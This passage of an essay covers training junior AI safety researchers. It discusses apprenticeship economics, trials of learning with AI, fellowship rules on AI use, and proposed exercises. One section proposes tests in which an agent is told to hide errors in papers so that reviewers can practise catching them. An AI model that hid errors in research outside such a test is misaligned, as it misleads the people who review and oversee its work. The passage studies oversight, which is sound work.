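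Agents could also produce less for people to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that keep most of the information. Another agent would try to predict the original findings from the new studies, and its accuracy would show how much information they preserved. Reviewers could then read all of the new studies closely. However, if the original studies shared a false assumption, the new ones would probably contain it too.

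### Testing reviewers on known errors

An experiment to test whether researchers notice bad AI work needs cases where somebody already knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research finished too recently for the AI to have learned the results, or tasks that specialists can grade but non-specialists can't. They also suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

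An experiment could combine these ideas with a comparison of junior and senior researchers. Agents would write reports on finished but unpublished safety projects, and the original researchers would mark the errors. Half of the reports would contain a serious error, either one the agent made itself or one of a kind that people often make. Junior and senior researchers would then review the reports, with or without an AI checker at random, and say how confident they were in each verdict. The sound reports are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Afterwards, reviewers would estimate how much the checker had helped them, which would show whether they still misjudge its help.

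With 60 juniors and 60 seniors reviewing ten reports each, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 16 points between juniors and seniors working without the checker. A difference in how much the checker helped the two groups would have to be about 23 points or more to be detected. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are calculated as if each person's reviews were independent.

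If seniors caught many more errors of both kinds, expertise would protect against overreliance, and uneven AI help would tend to widen the expertise gap. If seniors were better only at catching human-like errors, a laboratory couldn't make its automated research safe just by having senior staff review it. If juniors with the checker did as well as seniors, even on errors the checker missed, juniors could take over much of the reviewing.

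## Whether newcomers can learn while AI does the junior work

Routine work gives junior researchers practice, and they also do it in exchange for teaching from more experienced people. Few newcomers can afford to pay for a mentor's time, and banks won't lend against future expertise, but a junior can run the mentor's experiments, clean the data and make the plots. If an agent does all this for a few dollars an hour, the junior has much less to offer in return.

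### The bargain behind apprenticeship

In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), the economists Garicano and Rayo model how AI changes this exchange. Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that AI has two opposite effects on how profitable juniors are to train. It lowers the profit by raising the floor, the skill level at which juniors become useful, since they must now be able to do something AI can't do alone. It increases the profit by raising the ceiling, the amount a fully trained person can produce, since they produce more with AI than without it.

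Garicano and Rayo define the *expertise leverage ratio* as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, and further progress in AI could make whole careers collapse.

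A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces X a year, and the senior keeps everything the junior produces during training. The junior can leave at any time and live off what they already know, so the senior has to teach slowly enough that staying is always worthwhile. If both discount the future at a rate r, a junior with s years of training left can know only enough to produce X·e^(−rs) a year. Over T years of training, the senior's takings are worth this much in today's money:

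T × X × e^(−rT)

This is highest when T = 1/r, which is five years if r is 20%. The junior then starts out producing X/e and ends up producing X. As long as AI alone produces less than X/e, it doesn't replace any of the junior's work. If AI produces more than that, the senior must first give away enough knowledge for the junior to produce more than the AI, which leaves less to teach in exchange for work. The table keeps X fixed as AI improves.

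| Trained person's output relative to AI's | Years of training | Value of the bargain to the senior |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 73% |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 24% |

As AI improves, the value of a newcomer's work to a senior researcher falls slowly at first and then quickly. Teaching also takes up the senior researcher's time, so training newcomers in exchange for their work could stop being worthwhile well before AI matches a trained person.

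Nobody seems to have estimated the ratio for safety research, and it probably varies a lot within the field. On problems that a computer can score, AI agents have already outperformed published researchers' ideas, so a mentor may have little left to teach newcomers. The ratio is probably much higher for interpreting ambiguous results.

Safety research also has funders who pay for training directly. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and housing and meals for 12 weeks. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Mentors therefore don't have to recover a salary from what a fellow produces.

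This also avoids a problem that Garicano describes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the trained employee to a rival. Law firms dealt with this by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, so juniors earned money for the firm while they learned. A charity that funds safety research has less reason to care which organisation a fellow ends up in.

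But a stipend doesn't create more mentors, who are already scarce. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes how experienced workers might hand tasks to AI and supervise its output, as they used to do with juniors. A senior researcher with ten spare hours a week could spend them mentoring a fellow or supervising a few agents, and the agents may well produce more this year.

Alternatively, employers might keep junior jobs but fill them with harder work. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a model of how firms develop experts, only entry-level work that AI can't do still develops them. Juniors would therefore have to start on the hardest tasks and answer for the results, even though they would do the work worse than a senior would. In safety research, a fellow might have to decide in the first month whether a surprising result is real, and some projects that a senior could have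 saved would fail.

Newcomers can also train where mistakes do little harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes practice done for experience from work done for output, and gives law students' mock trials as an example of practice. Somebody would have to fund a mock safety project, since it wouldn't produce anything useful, but a wrong conclusion wouldn't mislead anyone.

### What learning trials have found

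Even if somebody pays for their training, newcomers may not learn much if AI does most of their work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chat interface that would answer anything. Others used a version that gave hints instead of answers and included input from teachers, and a control group had only their textbook and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports the results relative to the control group.

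| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 48% better | 17% worse |
| AI that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

Most students with unrestricted AI asked it for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Part of the harm to their learning may therefore have come from copying mistakes. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, but students who can rely on the answer have even less reason to work it out.

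The hint group did more than twice as well as the control group during practice but learned no more. For mentors, a fellow's excellent AI-assisted report is similarly poor evidence that the fellow has learned anything.

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the control group averaged 56% and the AI group scored about 7 points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later the AI group was still 4 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

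Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since more people in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules of the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted this, the gain was 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

Students who had the AI write for them got much better grades on the first essay, but this advantage disappeared on the second, which everybody wrote without AI. Those who mainly asked for explanations still did somewhat better on the later test than the control group. Contractor and Reyes didn't assign students to use AI in either way, and only about six students had it do the work throughout. The time limit probably made AI look better for learning, because nobody had much to gain from finishing early, whereas a junior researcher with a deadline might use AI to spend less time on the material.

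Two reviews from 2026 pool many such studies. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised trials with students, all of which barred AI from the final test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. The effects are in standard deviations.

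| | Effect on test scores | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 trials in various subjects, AI barred from the test | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Programming, all ten studies | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Programming, AI barred from the test | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Programming, AI allowed in the test | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

A gain of 0.19 standard deviations would move an average student ahead of about 58% of the control group. The programming studies show a large benefit only when people could use AI during the test, and such tests measure how well people perform with AI more than what they learned. The estimate for tests without AI is close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the one in other subjects. Only four of the ten programming studies were experiments, and the others compared groups that may have differed from the start.

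Neither review quite covers the situation of a junior safety researcher. Contractor and Reyes left out trials on working professionals, including Shen and Tamkin's, in which developers who used AI learned less about a new tool. In several of the 14 trials, AI gave students teaching or feedback on top of their usual lessons. An agent that writes a fellow's experiment instead takes away some of the practice, so its effect on learning could easily be worse than the average in these trials.

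### Who learns most with AI

The gap in unaided skill could widen even if AI helps people learn, because seniors may learn more from it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which lawyers used an AI assistant to draft patent documents. When they later worked without the assistant, senior lawyers did better work, but junior lawyers did not. This may be because the seniors knew enough to see why the AI's draft was better than their own.

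Anand's trial is more encouraging for newcomers. Its 179 participants, mostly engineering undergraduates, studied how language models work, which new safety researchers also have to learn. They studied for at least three hours a day for three days, using either ChatGPT or any resources except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam, and the other group averaged 48%. Skill at questioning and checking AI predicted who gained from using it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who knew little at the start gained a lot if they were good at using AI, and much less if they weren't.

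The results call for some caution because 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only 9 out of the group with it. The paper also describes its measure of skill with AI inconsistently, first as students' ratings of themselves and later as inferred from their behaviour.

Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also got a concept map, a list of the main topics with a suggested order for studying them. They averaged 45% on the exam, versus 38% for beginners without one, and their scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. The maps seemed to help the beginners who were worst at using AI the most, but the evidence for this and for the higher average is weak. Asking another group of beginners to study for an extra hour a day made no difference. A mentor could write one map and give it to every new fellow.

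Mentors could also check AI-written teaching material before newcomers see it. *Verified, not generated* reports on an economics course in which a teaching assistant checked AI-written podcasts, questions and study guides. Marks were on average 2.34 points out of 50 higher than earlier results predicted, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The study wasn't randomised, and the average gain is less certain when a few very low marks from the year before are excluded. This approach would probably work better for statistics or the basics of machine learning, where mentors can compare the material with a textbook, than for research judgement.

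### Whether newcomers should write their own code

In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, advises newcomers to let AI write all the code for a 30-hour project. BlueDot argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so newcomers should spend the time on research taste, which develops over many rounds of choosing an experiment and being surprised by the result. It also says they will have more time to write up their findings and will practise coding with AI, which productive safety researchers do anyway.

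The arithmetic favours BlueDot Impact's position. Suppose a newcomer needs six hours to code an experiment by hand or half an hour with an agent, and two hours either way to plan it and think about the results. In 30 hours, they could finish three experiments by hand or twelve with the agent.

Running more experiments doesn't train every part of research taste equally. A newcomer can learn from twelve quick results how often they guessed correctly, but not whether the questions were worth asking.

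BlueDot Impact accepts that newcomers have to know whether AI-written code does what they intended. It suggests that they ask the model that wrote the code to summarise it, then question the model until they are confident. This is risky because if the model got the experiment wrong in the code, its summary may well contain the same mistake. Newcomers who can't read the code could instead mark 20 model replies by hand and check whether the scoring program gives those replies the same marks.

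The case for unaided practice is that people learn partly through difficulty. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this "productive struggle", meaning sustained work on tasks that require explanation, correcting errors and reasoning under uncertainty.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. BlueDot Impact says there is "a time and a place" for writing code by hand, and its advice is about a 30-hour project, while expertise takes years. People can still explain results and reason about uncertain ones when an agent has written the code. They mainly lose practice at correcting errors, a skill newcomers will need if they hope to supervise agents. A newcomer could reasonably use agents throughout a short project, then work without them for some weeks of a longer fellowship.

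### What fellowships allow

The published rules mostly cover how people get into the field. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants to use language models anywhere in their application unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS says it checks for this and may disqualify people. It also says applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who reach the test for empirical research also take a three- to five-hour coding assessment.

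Individual mentors also set their own tasks. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda asked applicants for a 2025 round to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem, and linked to advice on using language models for research. Such a task selects for what applicants can do with AI, rather than the unaided skill that a test without AI would select for.

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) lets job applicants use Claude to polish an application they have drafted themselves and to prepare for interviews. They can't use it in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic allows it. The guidance doesn't mention the Anthropic Fellows Program, which may have its own rules.

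Neither MATS nor Anthropic appears to have published rules on how fellows may use AI once they have started their research. TARDIS, an astrophysics software project, has such rules for its mentored contributors. Under its *AI and LLM Usage Policy*, they must disclose any use of AI and be able to explain all the AI-generated code they submit, or face disqualification.

### Exercises that might build judgement

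Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which all learners had the same AI tool, but some also had instructions or restrictions meant to make them do more of the thinking. In four of the six, this raised scores on a later test without AI. The largest gain was 0.78 standard deviations, from a structured sequence of prompts in a trial by Hou and colleagues, though the trial had only 95 students in three groups. In a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, taking notes as well as using AI added 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. In one by Bastani and colleagues, students who got hints scored 0.18 higher than those with unrestricted AI, but this only cancelled out the harm from unrestricted AI.

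Advice alone has had mixed results. Written guidance on using AI raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations in a trial by Gallegos. In a trial by Franco and colleagues, such guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results. Bassner and colleagues found that students learned no more from a programming tutor designed to guide them than from ordinary ChatGPT.

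Making people work alone before they get AI help isn't obviously better for learning. Fischer and colleagues gave some economics students an AI tutor from the start and others only after ten minutes of reading by themselves. Compared with students who had only the textbook, those with immediate access gained 0.34 standard deviations and those who had to wait gained 0.13, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

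None of these experiments tried the following four exercises, so for safety training they are only proposals.

Fellows could write down a prediction before an agent runs each experiment. Suppose a fellow gives an 80% chance that a model will break more rules in realistic tests than in obvious ones. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. The fellow scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if right and 0.8² = 0.64 if wrong, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. After 40 experiments, the fellow could see whether their average score was falling. They could also lower it by choosing experiments with obvious results, so it would be better for fellows and mentors to predict the results of the same experiments.

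TARDIS's policy already requires people to be able to explain their code, but that rule isn't evidence that explaining code teaches them anything. A fellow could also memorise the agent's explanation. A mentor would learn more by asking how removing a particular line would change the results.

A third exercise is to plant errors in a working experiment and have fellows look for them without AI. For example, the scoring program might cut off long replies, or the two sets of prompts might differ in length. This would replace some of the debugging practice that fellows lose by using agents. Some experiments should contain no planted errors, because researchers also have to learn when to stop looking.

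Finally, a fellow and a mentor could rank the same ten project proposals separately and then compare their reasons. Experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, so a fellow who copied one mentor's ranking might learn only that mentor's preferences. To reduce this risk, several mentors could take part, or the fellow and mentor could rank proposals for projects that have since finished and compare their rankings with the results.

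The four exercises take different amounts of mentors' time. Fellows can check their own predictions against the results, an agent could plant the errors and keep a record of them, and fellows could explain code to one another. Comparing rankings takes the most time from experienced people, but it is the only exercise in which fellows directly practise choosing what to work on.
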